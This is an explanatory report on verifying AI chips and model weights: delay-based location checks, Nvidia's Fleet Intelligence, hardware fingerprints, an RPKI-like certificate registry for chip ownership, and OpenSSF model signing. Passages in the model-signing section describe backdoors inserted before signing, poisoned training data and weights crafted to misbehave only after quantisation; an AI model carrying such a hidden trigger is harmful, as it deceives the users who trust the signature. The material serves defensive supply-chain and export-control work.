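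Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, so a chip is usually much nearer than the distance limit set by its response time. A chip in the right place can fail the test because its connection is slow, so a late answer doesn't establish where the chip is. Operators can delay an answer but cannot make the signal arrive early, so they can fake a greater distance but not a shorter one. Answers to several landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be.

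The method depends entirely on the device key, because any cheap computer near the landmark could reply in time and only the signature shows that the reply came from the chip. Anyone with a copy of the key can use a computer in Malaysia to sign replies for a chip in China.

Satellite positioning would be hard to use instead, because its signals do not penetrate data centre walls and are easy to fake. Delay checks are also relatively cheap. Transformer reports that Grunewald's institute estimated a need for 100 to 500 landmark servers worldwide at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s with servers rented from Google's cloud, so dedicated landmarks may not be necessary. The institute's researchers thought the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. Industry groups were more doubtful and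 asked for a full feasibility review before Congress acted on the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has since made location part of a commercial product. Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026, is a monitoring service for operators of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud, where the operator sees its chips listed by site, with their use, power consumption, temperature and errors. Nvidia has published the agent's source code and says the agent is read-only, meaning it cannot change the server's settings. The service is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants.

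Fleet Intelligence also runs the attestation described above, daily or on demand, and shows whether each chip passed. It can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips, including the H100, can report their condition to the service, but the service does not cryptographically check their identity.

The evidence for location is less clear. According to Exame, Reuters revealed in December 2025 that Nvidia had technology that could estimate a chip's country from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not explained how audits will verify location. Nvidia's technical description mentions a signature only on the GPU's measurements. The other data come from a program on a server the operator controls, so a dishonest operator might be able to alter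 them unless Nvidia has protections it has not described.

In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to chips, which gives Nvidia leverage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Enrolment was otherwise still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

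On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider rule that will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery. The announcement did not specify when the rule takes effect, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

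Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what one leading developer uses to train its systems. By Nvidia's figure, the service runs at scale but covers only a small part of the chips in use, and any Hopper chips it covers lack the attestation.

A smuggler has no reason to install the agent, so Fleet Intelligence will mostly help detect diversion when chips fail to report. If a neocloud bought 5,000 chips and 1,000 of them never report or stop reporting, someone can ask where they went. That requires comparing the reports with sales records and accounting for every chip that is merely broken or in storage. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A company that is barred from importing the chips can rent them over the Internet from a data centre abroad, and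 the US Commerce Department introduced separate rules on such remote access on 19 November 2026.

### Hardware fingerprints instead of keys

Physical access to a chip can expose its device key, and anyone who has the key can answer challenges as that chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel therefore proposed that delay checks identify a GPU by a hardware fingerprint, a set of measurements that captures the slight manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. Because the fingerprint is measured from the chip itself, there is no stored secret to copy. In tests that Tee and Happel call small-scale, their prototype re-identified GPUs with an accuracy of "up to 100%".

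That result shows that the idea is worth pursuing, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on fleets of real size. If a method makes no mistakes in 50 independent trials, for example, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. False matches also increase with the number of chips on file. If two different chips looked alike in one comparison out of 10,000, an unlabelled chip compared with 100,000 stored fingerprints would match about ten wrong ones.

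A working system would also need a trusted party to record each chip's fingerprint, most likely at the factory, before the chip reached anyone with a motive to cheat. The fingerprint would have to stay recognisable as the chip aged and its temperature changed, and it would have to be impossible for a different machine to simulate. For a delay check, the chip would also have to produce its fingerprint quickly, because uncertainty about how long this takes loosens the limit on distance, just as uncertainty about signing time does.

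## A certificate hierarchy for who holds which chips

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which certifies who has the right to use which blocks of Internet addresses, is the nearest working model for a certified chip registry. Addresses resemble AI chips in that each has a unique number, a few organisations hand them out in bulk, and holders divide, lease and resell them.

### How the RPKI certifies addresses

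The Internet consists of separately run networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. Networks traditionally accepted these announcements without proof, so any network operator could divert traffic by announcing somebody else's addresses.

*An Infrastructure to Support Secure Internet Routing* (Lepinski and Kent, 2012) describes a remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), that follows the existing distribution of Internet addresses. A central body allocates large blocks to five regional registries. These allocate smaller blocks to Internet providers, sometimes through national registries, and the providers pass parts of their blocks on to customers. Under the RPKI, whoever allocates a block also issues a certificate that binds the recipient's public key to it. The recipient can use its key to certify part of the block to someone else, or to sign a statement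 of which network may announce the addresses. Network operators download the certificates and statements, verify the chains, and can set their routers to drop any announcement that conflicts with the verified statements.

The issuer of an RPKI certificate chooses the subject's name, which must not be descriptive and may be only a customer number from the issuer's database, so the certificate does not identify the holder. Lepinski and Kent explain that this spares issuers the cost and liability of verifying identities. In Ellison and colleagues' terms, an RPKI certificate is an authorisation certificate in X.509 format. *Resource Certificate Profile* (Huston, 2012) defines it as a statement that the issuer has granted the subject a "right-of-use", which is less than ownership. According to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), which examines weaknesses in the RPKI's standards and software, a later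 standard forbids using the RPKI to authenticate real-world data outside the system, so an RPKI key is unsuitable for signing a sales contract.

A chip registry could copy this separation. Companies often treat the size of their chip stocks as confidential, so the certificates could link chips to customer numbers while the registry kept the names in a closed file. A regulator with access to that file could use credentials such as the vLEI to check the companies and their officers.

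The RPKI's main protection against false claims is a containment rule. If *R*(*X*) is the set of addresses in *X*'s certificate, every link in a chain must satisfy

*R*(child) ⊆ *R*(parent)

This makes the system much stricter than the one for websites, where almost any CA can issue a certificate for any site. Someone who steals an Internet provider's key can certify only that provider's addresses. When an allocation ends, the issuer must revoke its certificate.

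Issuers publish their certificates in public directories. Each directory also contains a manifest, a signed list of the current files and their hashes. Someone who downloads the directory can tell from the manifest whether a file is missing or out of date.

### A sale of 4,096 chips

No public system does the same for chips. The hypothetical example below combines the RPKI's rules with two proposals for transferring addresses, *Resource Transfer in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure* (Austein, Bush and colleagues, 2015) and *Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Resource Transfer Protocol and Transfer Authorization Object* (Barnes, 2014). Both drafts expired without becoming standards.

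A chip maker has a certificate for chips 1 to 100,000. It delivers chips 1 to 16,384 to buyer A and issues A a certificate for them. A later sells the last 4,096 of these chips to buyer B.

1. A signs a transfer order that lists chips 12,289 to 16,384 and identifies both A's and B's public keys.
2. A and B each send the maker a signed request to carry out this order.
3. The maker checks the signatures and confirms that A's certificate covers all 4,096 chips. It also confirms that A has not certified any of them to somebody else, for instance under a lease.
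4. The maker marks the chips as "in transfer" and accepts no other order for them.
5. B receives the chips, sends them random challenges to confirm from their device keys that they are the right ones, and pays.
6. A and B both confirm that the sale is complete. The maker revokes A's old certificate and publishes two new ones in a single update.

| Certificate | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
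| Maker | 1–100,000 | 1–100,000 (same certificate) |
| Buyer A | 1–16,384 | 1–12,288 (reissued) |
| Buyer B | None | 12,289–16,384 (new) |

The maker's certificate stays the same because it still covers every chip. A keeps its key, so the certificates it has issued for its remaining chips still verify. If A has leased chips 1 to 4,096 to company C and certified the lease, C does not have to do anything.

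When chips are sold, the seller loses its certificate before the buyer gets a new one, so that the same hardware doesn't have two registered holders. Austein and colleagues use the opposite order for addresses because, unlike chips, addresses must stay reachable while traffic moves from one network to the other.

If A had sold the chips without involving the maker, by issuing B a certificate under its own, A would have remained above B in the hierarchy and could have revoked B's certificate after taking the money. A sale therefore has to go through an authority above both parties, although a certificate issued by A would suit a lease.

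Both parties must sign. A's signature prevents B from claiming chips that A never sold, and B's prevents A from registering chips to a company that never bought them. Registered holders would presumably have duties, such as telling an inspector where their chips are, so a smuggler who had already sent 4,096 chips abroad would have good reason to register them to an unsuspecting firm. B's request also shows that B has the private key for its new certificate.

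The final confirmation guards against buyers and sellers who back out halfway. Austein and colleagues imagined giving each party half of a virtual torn banknote. The sale would be complete once the authority had received both halves, but they never worked out the protocol. They also saw that a seller might withhold its half in the hope of selling the same addresses again. The authority would then have to remove those addresses from the seller's certificate without the seller's consent.

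### How false sales come to light

Suppose A tries to sell chip 20,000, which it never held. If A sends the maker a transfer order, the maker finds that A's certificate does not cover the chip and refuses. A could instead sign a certificate for the chip without the maker. The signature would verify, but the certificate would fail the containment rule, so anyone who checked the chain would reject it.

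A more careful fraudster might mix true and false claims. After the sale to B, A could sign a certificate for chips 12,000 to 20,000, of which it holds only the first 289. The RPKI's original rule rejects the whole certificate. *RPKI Validation Reconsidered* (Huston, Michaelson and colleagues, 2017) argued that this made the system fragile and proposed accepting a certificate for the part its issuer holds. Under that rule, A's certificate would be valid for 289 chips. This limits the damage from clerical errors, though a chip registry should still investigate the other 7,712.

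Selling one chip twice is harder to catch. If A has sold chip 15,000 to B and then offers it to company D, the maker will refuse the second order, because the chip is either in transfer or no longer in A's certificate. But A can also issue certificates of its own, and it might certify chip 5,000 to both D and company E. Both certificates satisfy the containment rule, since A does hold chip 5,000. The RPKI tolerates such overlaps, and the overlap in Austein and colleagues' transfers depends on that. A chip registry would need a further rule for any two certificates from the same issuer:

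*R*(D) ∩ *R*(E) = ∅

Nobody can check this rule from a single chain. D would have to see every certificate that A had issued, so A would have to publish them all with a manifest, and relying parties would have to ignore any certificate the manifest left out. Even then, A could show D one manifest and E another. *From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) calls this a "mirror world" attack and proposes that relying parties compare hashes of the manifests they have received, which would reveal the difference.

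These checks protect D only if it looks at the registry before it pays. They also cover only the certificates, so A could keep 100 of the chips it sold to B and pass them to a smuggler, and the certificates would still appear valid until someone challenged the hardware.

### Sales across borders

A worldwide hierarchy might have national registries between the maker and the buyers. Suppose A, registered in the United States, sells chips to B, registered in Malaysia. Austein and colleagues point out that the authority above both sides can remove a resource from the seller's branch but cannot force it down the buyer's branch. Every registry between that authority and B must agree to certify the chips to the next level down, so Malaysia's registry could block the sale by doing nothing.

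The United States would have less control over the seller's side unless the rules also required the US registry's consent. Resource certificates do not record whether the holder may resell, and Austein and colleagues expected people to settle such questions by hand. An export licence would therefore have to be a separate document that the maker checks before approving the transfer.

For political reasons, the RPKI has no single root, and each regional registry serves as its own. When addresses move between regions, the registry giving them up certifies them to a special CA run by the receiving registry. A hierarchy for chips could avoid this complication because each chip has only one maker, which could serve as the common authority for every sale of that chip, provided that governments accepted a private company as the root.

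### Proposals for chip registries

Published proposals for chip registries focus more on counting chips than on certificates. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "chip-owner directory" as part of a system for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save some of the weights held in their memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner to show which training run had produced the saved weights. They would need a complete list of the owner's chips to pick at random.

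Shavit would start the directory at the factory. Monitors would count silicon wafers as they left the production lines and track them as other plants cut them into chips and packaged them. The last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique number to that owner, and owners would report later resales and damaged chips. An international group of governments might run the monitoring, because no single country can watch the whole supply chain. The random inspections would also test the directory, since a chip found in the wrong place would reveal an error.

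The directory would give inspectors the chip count that attestation alone cannot supply. Shavit doesn't specify how buyer and seller would prove a transfer to the directory, but signed transfers could serve as that proof. Shavit also acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of data-centre AI chips had already been sold by 2023, and that governments might be unable to find many of them. A directory that began with new chips would miss those already sold, although they would matter less as faster chips replaced them.

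Another approach is for each company in the supply chain to sign a chip's identifier when it hands the chip on, as in a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin cited in nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The signatures form a verifiable history that starts at the factory. The scheme needs no central authority, but that makes double sales harder to catch. A seller can sign the same chip over to two buyers, and each will see a complete history, so only a shared record would reveal both handovers.

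The blog post covers the start of the chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, very likely burns an identifier into each chip while the chip is still on the wafer. An industry standard for these identifiers encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. The author infers from this that TSMC also keeps an archive of all the identifiers, and proposes that the company commit to the archive cryptographically so that any later alteration would be detectable.

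The commitment would use a Merkle tree. TSMC would hash each chip's record, join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, and repeat this until a single hash, the root of the tree, remained. TSMC would publish only this root and update it with each new batch. Deleting or changing a record would change the root, so the archive would no longer match the published value. TSMC could later prove to an inspector that a particular chip was in the archive without revealing the other records. For an archive of a million chips, the proof would be the chip's record and 20 hashes totaling 640 bytes.

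This would cost almost nothing and would protect against tampering by insiders. In December 2025, US authorities shut down a network that had used shell companies and false documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. An employee working with such a network might try to erase the diverted chips from the production records. According to the blog post, Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets, so the threat from insiders is plausible.

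The commitment would show which chips TSMC had recorded, but not where they went or whether TSMC had left any out from the start. The author considers such an omission far-fetched, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it. This argument is reasonable for chips made years ago but weaker for future batches, since the motive now exists. Shavit's monitoring of production lines would cover this gap.

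A published root doesn't reveal how many chips are in the archive, so inspectors would need access to the records to count them. They could then compare that total with the maker's certificates. Suppose the archive listed 110,000 chips, of which 7,000 had failed testing, and the maker's certificates covered 100,000. The maker would have to explain the remaining 3,000. The comparison would require a table linking TSMC's identifiers to those in the maker's certificates, unless both companies used the same identifiers.

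### Who would check the certificates

An Internet address is useful only if other networks send traffic to it, so operators who check the RPKI can enforce it themselves by dropping unauthorised routes. A chip, however, computes just as fast with a revoked certificate or none at all, so a chip registry has no effect until some relying party denies the chip's holder something.

Even partial enforcement of the RPKI limits the spread of bad routes. In March 2026, 60.3% of routes worldwide matched a signed authorisation, 2.0% conflicted with one and 37.7% had none, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry. APNIC put the rate at which networks drop conflicting routes at only 26.6% worldwide and 61.3% in the North American registry's region. Yet Kentik, a network-monitoring company, found that such routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet, because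 many of the largest networks reject them. A few large carriers can block a bad route for everyone who depends on them. Chip certificates lack an equivalent check in a private data centre, because its owner can run uncertified chips without going through a carrier.

In Shavit's proposal, the relying party is an inspector. The other candidates in the table below are inferences from what these organisations already do.

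| Relying party | When it would check | What it could refuse | How a cheat could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's update server | When a chip's operator requests new software | Updates and support | Use old software or get a copy elsewhere |
| Cloud or hosting company | Before it installs chips | Space and power | Build a private data centre |
| Customs | When a shipment crosses the border | Passage | Declare the goods as something else |
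| Regulator | During an inspection | Permission to operate | Keep the site secret |
| Buyer or lender | Before paying | Money | Deal with someone who doesn't ask |

Update servers are the easiest to automate, because the maker could check a chip's attestation and its holder's certificate in the same exchange. However, a cluster that works today will keep working without updates, so its operator would lose security fixes and new features but could still train models.

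Customs officers would be well placed to notice a shipment of chips registered to a company that had no licence to export them. According to the blog post on TSMC, an inspector can read a chip's identifier through test pins on the circuit board, using a standard adapter and without opening the package. But officers open only a small share of shipments, and the smugglers in the 2025 case used falsified shipping documents.

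Buyers and lenders have the best reason to check certificates, because they would lose their own money on stolen or already pledged chips. If they paid more for certified chips, lawful owners would want to register theirs. A registry could become accurate for the lawful market without a government order. It would have less influence on buyers who cannot buy chips lawfully and expect to pay smugglers' prices anyway.

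Every relying party would also have to decide what to do with a chip that has no certificate. Refusing all such chips would penalise the lawful owners of chips that predate the registry, but accepting them all would let smugglers avoid the check by staying unregistered. The RPKI partly solves a similar problem by treating a route as unknown only if no signed authorisation covers its addresses. Once an authorisation covers a large block, a route for any part of that block is invalid unless it has a matching authorisation. Similarly, a chip would count as unknown only if it fell outside every maker's certified range. If a maker had a certificate for chips 1 to 100,000 but had issued no certificate for chip 50,000 to anyone else, that chip should still be in the maker's stock, and its appearance in a data centre would need an explanation.

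With O'Gara and colleagues' encrypted links, chips could also check one another's certificates and refuse to exchange data with any chip that lacked a valid one, much as a router drops an invalid route. The registry would then be close to a system of run licences, because whoever controlled the certificates could stop a cluster from working.

### The power of a parent over its children

The RPKI's designers wanted to protect routing from dishonest networks and assumed that the registries could be trusted. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) examines what happens if a registry makes mistakes, is hacked or comes under pressure from a government. It compares the hierarchy to a system of leases in which the landlord can evict a tenant over a business or political dispute. An address holder who loses a certificate this way has few alternatives,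 because only an authority whose own block contains the addresses can issue a new one, whereas a website owner in a similar dispute can go to another CA.

When an authority revokes a certificate, the revocation appears on a public list. But Cooper, Heilman and colleagues found that an authority can also delete a certificate from its directory or overwrite it with one for a smaller block, and that both are difficult to tell from routine changes.

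An authority can even invalidate a single authorisation two levels below it. In one modelled example, the provider Sprint wants to disable a route authorisation for 4,096 addresses that belongs to its customer, Continental Broadband. Revoking the customer's certificate would also disable four other authorisations, and the resulting outcry might deter Sprint. Instead, Sprint overwrites the certificate with one that lacks 256 of the 4,096 addresses. The target authorisation becomes invalid because it now covers addresses that its parent certificate doesn't, while the other four remain valid.

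The same trick would work on chips. To harm company C, which leases chips 1 to 4,096 from A, the maker could reissue A's certificate without chip 2,000. To an outsider, this would look like a record of one broken chip. Under the strict containment rule, C's whole certificate would become invalid, and A's other customers would notice nothing. Under the more lenient rule from Huston and colleagues, C would lose only chip 2,000, so that rule protects against abuse as well as clerical errors.

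*Adverse Actions by a Certification Authority (CA) or Repository Manager* (Kent and Ma, 2017) describes how a parent could go further by reissuing a child's certificate with a public key whose private key the parent holds. The parent could then sign anything in the child's place. In the chip example, the maker could forge A's signature on a transfer order, so requiring both parties to sign would no longer protect A. Relying parties might notice that A's key had changed without the usual period in which the old and new certificates coexist.

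Many small chip buyers would probably give the registry this power voluntarily. *pqRPKI* (2026) reports that running a CA is a burden, so many Internet providers let their regional registry run it for them and give instructions through a website. A large buyer that kept its own key in a hardware security module could at least show an order signed with the old key as evidence and challenge the maker to explain the new key.

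Governments can use these powers. Kent and Ma note that a court or agency may compel an authority to make harmful changes, and that these are unlikely to be reversed quickly. The affected holder may also be subject to another country's law. Cooper, Heilman and colleagues found that the North American registry could disable authorisations in Europe and the Middle East, although it answers only to its own members. A hierarchy with an American chip maker at the top would give US authorities similar reach over chips abroad. Goldberg and Forrest (2014), in *Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure*, argue more generally that such control points can be used to enforce many kinds of policy.

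The clearest examples of harm so far have come from errors. Heilman and colleagues monitored the RPKI from October 2013 to January 2014. On 20 December, manifests and revocation lists of the Latin American registry expired, and 4,217 pairs of address blocks and networks lost their valid status, at a time when the whole RPKI authorised only about 20,000 such pairs. In January, an overwritten certificate invalidated the authorisation of a network in Nigeria. A chip registry would need to expect similar mistakes, and its relying parties should not treat every missing certificate as proof of smuggling.

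To make abuse visible, Heilman and colleagues proposed requiring an authority to get signed consent from everyone below it who would lose addresses before revoking those addresses. Each manifest would contain the hash of the previous one, so relying parties could reconstruct every change. An authority could still revoke addresses without consent in an emergency, but relying parties' software would raise an alarm.

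For chips, this would trigger the same alarm for every justified revocation as for an abusive one, because a smuggler would never consent to losing a certificate. The alarm would still help a foreign company show that its certificate had been revoked against its will, but a court or a negotiation would have to decide who was right.

Relying parties can also limit an authority's power by choosing how to respond to its certificates. RPKI users may choose their own trust anchors, and a standard listed in *The Fault in Our Drafts* lets them set local exceptions to what the registries publish. Heilman and colleagues also describe a choice between dropping invalid routes and merely preferring valid ones. Dropping them stops more attacks, but it also lets a faulty or hostile registry take addresses offline. A cloud company faces the same choice when a customer's chip certificate disappears. Switching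 the chips off immediately stops a smuggler from using them, but it also cuts off a lawful customer whose registry has made a mistake. If the company gives the customer 30 days to explain, a mistake does little harm, but a smuggler could use that time to move the chips.

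## Signing keys for model weights

A weights file has no sealed secret key to prove its identity, so a registry cannot track copies of a model as it might track chips. But developers can sign the files, and in 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, published a common format for doing so, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents OMS as a way for recipients to verify that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has tampered with it since. Unlike certificates of chip ownership, OMS is already in use.

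### The OMS format, step by step

Suppose Example Lab releases a model with 70 billion weights, split into 28 files of 5 gigabytes each, 140 gigabytes in all. The lab's signing tool does the following.

1. It hashes every file with SHA-256. The 28 hashes of 32 bytes each take up 896 bytes.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs the path of each file with its hash. The manifest also covers smaller files that the model needs, such as its configuration and its tokenizer, which converts text into numbers.
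3. It signs the manifest, so a single signature covers the whole model.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the certificate or public key in a separate file beside the model. The weights files themselves do not change.

To verify the model, a user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the manifest's signature. If even one bit of a file has changed, its hash will not match, so the user can tell which file is wrong. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model, where deleting the configuration file makes verification fail even though the weights are intact.

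The manifest avoids problems with two older methods. If the lab signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the signed weights of one version with the signed configuration of another, and every signature would verify. If the lab signed the whole model as a single block, it would have to hash all 140 gigabytes again after correcting one line of the configuration. With a manifest, it can hash only the changed file and sign the new list.

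Checking a large model can add little time if the computer hashes the data as it downloads. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed this on 140 gigabytes of test data, which took 37 minutes to download from local storage. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing afterward added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again.

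### Three ways to tie the key to a name

OMS lets developers use almost any kind of key. The choice determines what a user learns about the signer.

With a company certificate, a CA binds the signing key to an organisation's name, as in the chain of three certificates described earlier. The name can refer to a legal person if the CA checked it against a company register. The private key can stay in a hardware security module, which the signing tool supports as of *model-signing 1.1.1*. But the format also accepts self-signed certificates, in which the signer certifies its own name without an outside check.

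Nvidia uses a company certificate. Its *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download this certificate from an Nvidia web address and treat it as the start of the certificate chain. Users who do so rely on the security of Nvidia's website to link the key to the company.

A key pair alone does not identify its owner. A user who received the public key directly from Example Lab can use it to check the lab's signatures, which may be enough between two companies that already work together. To anyone else, valid signatures on two models show only that the same unknown party signed both.

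Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets people sign without managing a long-lived key. It ties each signature to a login or an automated build process.

1. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. A build process presents a token from the platform that runs it instead.
2. The signing tool creates a temporary key pair. Sigstore's CA checks the login and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the developer's e-mail address or to the build process. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
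3. The tool signs the manifest. Sigstore enters the signature and the certificate in a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but from which none can be removed unnoticed.
4. The tool discards the private key and stores proof of the log entry with the signature.

A user who verifies the model has to specify the expected identity and login provider. The log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid, so the check still works after the certificate expires.

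| Method | Name the verifier gets | Is it a legal person? | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company certificate | An organisation's name | Yes, if the CA checked the company | The CA |
| Self-signed certificate | Any name the signer chose | Not established | Nobody |
| Bare key pair | None | No | Whoever supplied the public key |
| Sigstore with a personal login | An e-mail address | A person may be behind it, but nobody has checked | The login provider and Sigstore |
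| Sigstore with a build process | The name of an account and a process | No | The build platform and Sigstore |

An address such as release@examplelab.com suggests that the signer controlled a mailbox at that domain. The user still needs evidence that the company Example Lab controls the domain, and that whoever used the mailbox had authority to release models. Sigstore therefore helps mainly with the security of the key, which is one of the five premises that lead from a signature to an owner's consent. OMS does not prescribe a type of certificate, so a company could link its signature more closely to its legal identity by using a certificate that contains its LEI.

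Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them, but this is true only if somebody watches the log. An insider with access to the right login can still produce a valid signature, and the company will notice the entry only if it regularly searches the log for its own identities. With a conventional key, though, the company would have no public record to search.

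The log also reveals information that a laboratory may want to keep secret. If Example Lab signed an unreleased model through the public service, competitors could see when it did so. OMS supports private Sigstore installations, but outsiders cannot monitor their logs.

### Adoption

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Each model has a "Signed" badge, and users can verify the signature themselves with open-source software.

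Google has tried a different approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which an author uploads a model as usual and Kaggle automatically signs it through Sigstore, under the author's login identity. Signing takes the author almost no effort, but the signature covers the model as it reached Kaggle, so it cannot reveal a change made between training and upload.

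Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, has no comparable published figure for OMS signatures. The best available measurement is old and covers signed commits, which are individual changes to a repository that carry a signature. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders could not easily check even these signatures, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, as *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) points out. The share may have risen since, but these figures give no reason to think that signing was ever common there.

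Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures matter even if a site like Hugging Face protects its own files well, because this protection ends when files leave the site. Companies keep internal mirrors, other sites host copies, and staff carry files by hand into networks with no Internet connection. Users can still check a signature in all these places. The signature does not show which route the files took, because a model uploaded to two sites has the same signature on both.

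A signature protects users only if they check it, and few systems do this automatically. Kliukovkin reports that verification at deployment was still manual in mid-2026. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking it at upload, at deployment and whenever someone builds another model on it.

### Stolen and altered copies

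A thief who copies Example Lab's 140 gigabytes of weights can leave the signature file behind, and they will still work. If the thief publishes the files unchanged, the lab can show that their hashes match a manifest it signed earlier. Changing one bit in each file would defeat this comparison without noticeably affecting the model. The thief could also sign the altered files with a new key, and that signature would verify.

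Investigators would then have to compare the models themselves. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) examines two ways to do this, one based on patterns in the weights and the other on the model's behaviour. Its test cases include models from Nvidia's Nemotron family, some of which Nvidia built on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. Such comparisons can suggest that one model descends from another, but they only measure similarity, so they cannot provide the near-certainty of a matching hash.

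Lawful copies cause a similar problem. Many people run models on their own computers in quantised form, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the 140-gigabyte model shrinks to about 35 gigabytes. Quantising changes every hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies to the files these people use.

Whoever quantised the model, usually an outsider, can sign the new files. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature proves only who published them. A dishonest publisher could insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a certain input triggers) before signing, and the signature would still be valid. To confirm that the small model is a faithful version of the large one, a user has to repeat the quantisation and compare hashes.

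Publishers rarely provide enough information for that. Liu and Tsai could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded the build environment, which includes the compiler and the type of processor. Some builds combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, whereas others round after each operation. The tiny differences can change the stored weights and hence the hash.

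The files were often reproducible once the missing details were known. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published descriptions. After they supplied the right rounding setting and, for some models, the exact number of bits for each part of the model, seven of the eight quantised files they tested matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tried, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could therefore make quantised models checkable by adopting that setting and signing a list of all the inputs.

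Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, also invalidates the original signature. The company that did the fine-tuning can sign its own version and declare which model it started from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found such declarations for 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, but it does not establish how many of the others descend from an earlier model. The declaration is a tag that the uploader fills in, so even when present it is weak evidence of a model's origin.

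### Rival signatures and disputed dates

Because the signature is a separate file, any number of parties can sign the same model. Nvidia's documentation uses the example of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed and Nvidia distributes. A successful check shows that Nvidia published these exact files. Meta or a company unconnected to the model could also sign them, and all three signatures would verify.

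Nvidia writes that signing lets producers "assert ownership" of a model before release. "Assert" is accurate, because a signature can carry a claim of ownership but gives no reason to believe it. Who owns the weights is still a legal question.

Dates make the evidence somewhat stronger. Suppose an employee leaves Example Lab on 1 June to found a competitor, and both companies later claim to have created the same model. The lab presents a signature that it says it made on 10 May. The lab could have backdated the signature if it used a bare key and no timestamping service. A transparency log entry dated 10 May is much better evidence that the files existed by then.

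Even the log entry does not show who trained the model. Someone who stole the weights on 9 May could have signed them on 10 May and obtained the same kind of entry. Signing does not even require the weights, because a copy of the 28 hashes is enough to write and sign a manifest. A lab that expected such a dispute could log a signature on the weights every few days during training. A thief who took only the finished model could not produce that history. The lab might still lose in court if a contract gave the rights to someone else.

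(Dates also matter after the theft of a signing key, when verifiers have to separate the owner's old signatures from the thief's forgeries.)

A signature does not show that a model is safe. Google (2025) states that its approach protects users on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith. Liu and Tsai describe a case in which the original model's developer is the attacker and can craft weights that behave well at full precision but badly after an honest quantisation. The signatures on the original and quantised models would both verify, and anyone who repeated the quantisation would get exactly the published file.

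### Who may sign for a laboratory

A release signature is useful to outsiders only if the laboratory controls who can make one. In the Kaggle prototype, access lists determine which users may sign on behalf of an organisation. Hugging Face had looser controls, according to the 2023 study, and any member with write permission could modify every model their organisation owned. If the site had signed uploads automatically under those rules, a junior employee could have replaced the flagship model and had the replacement signed in the organisation's name.

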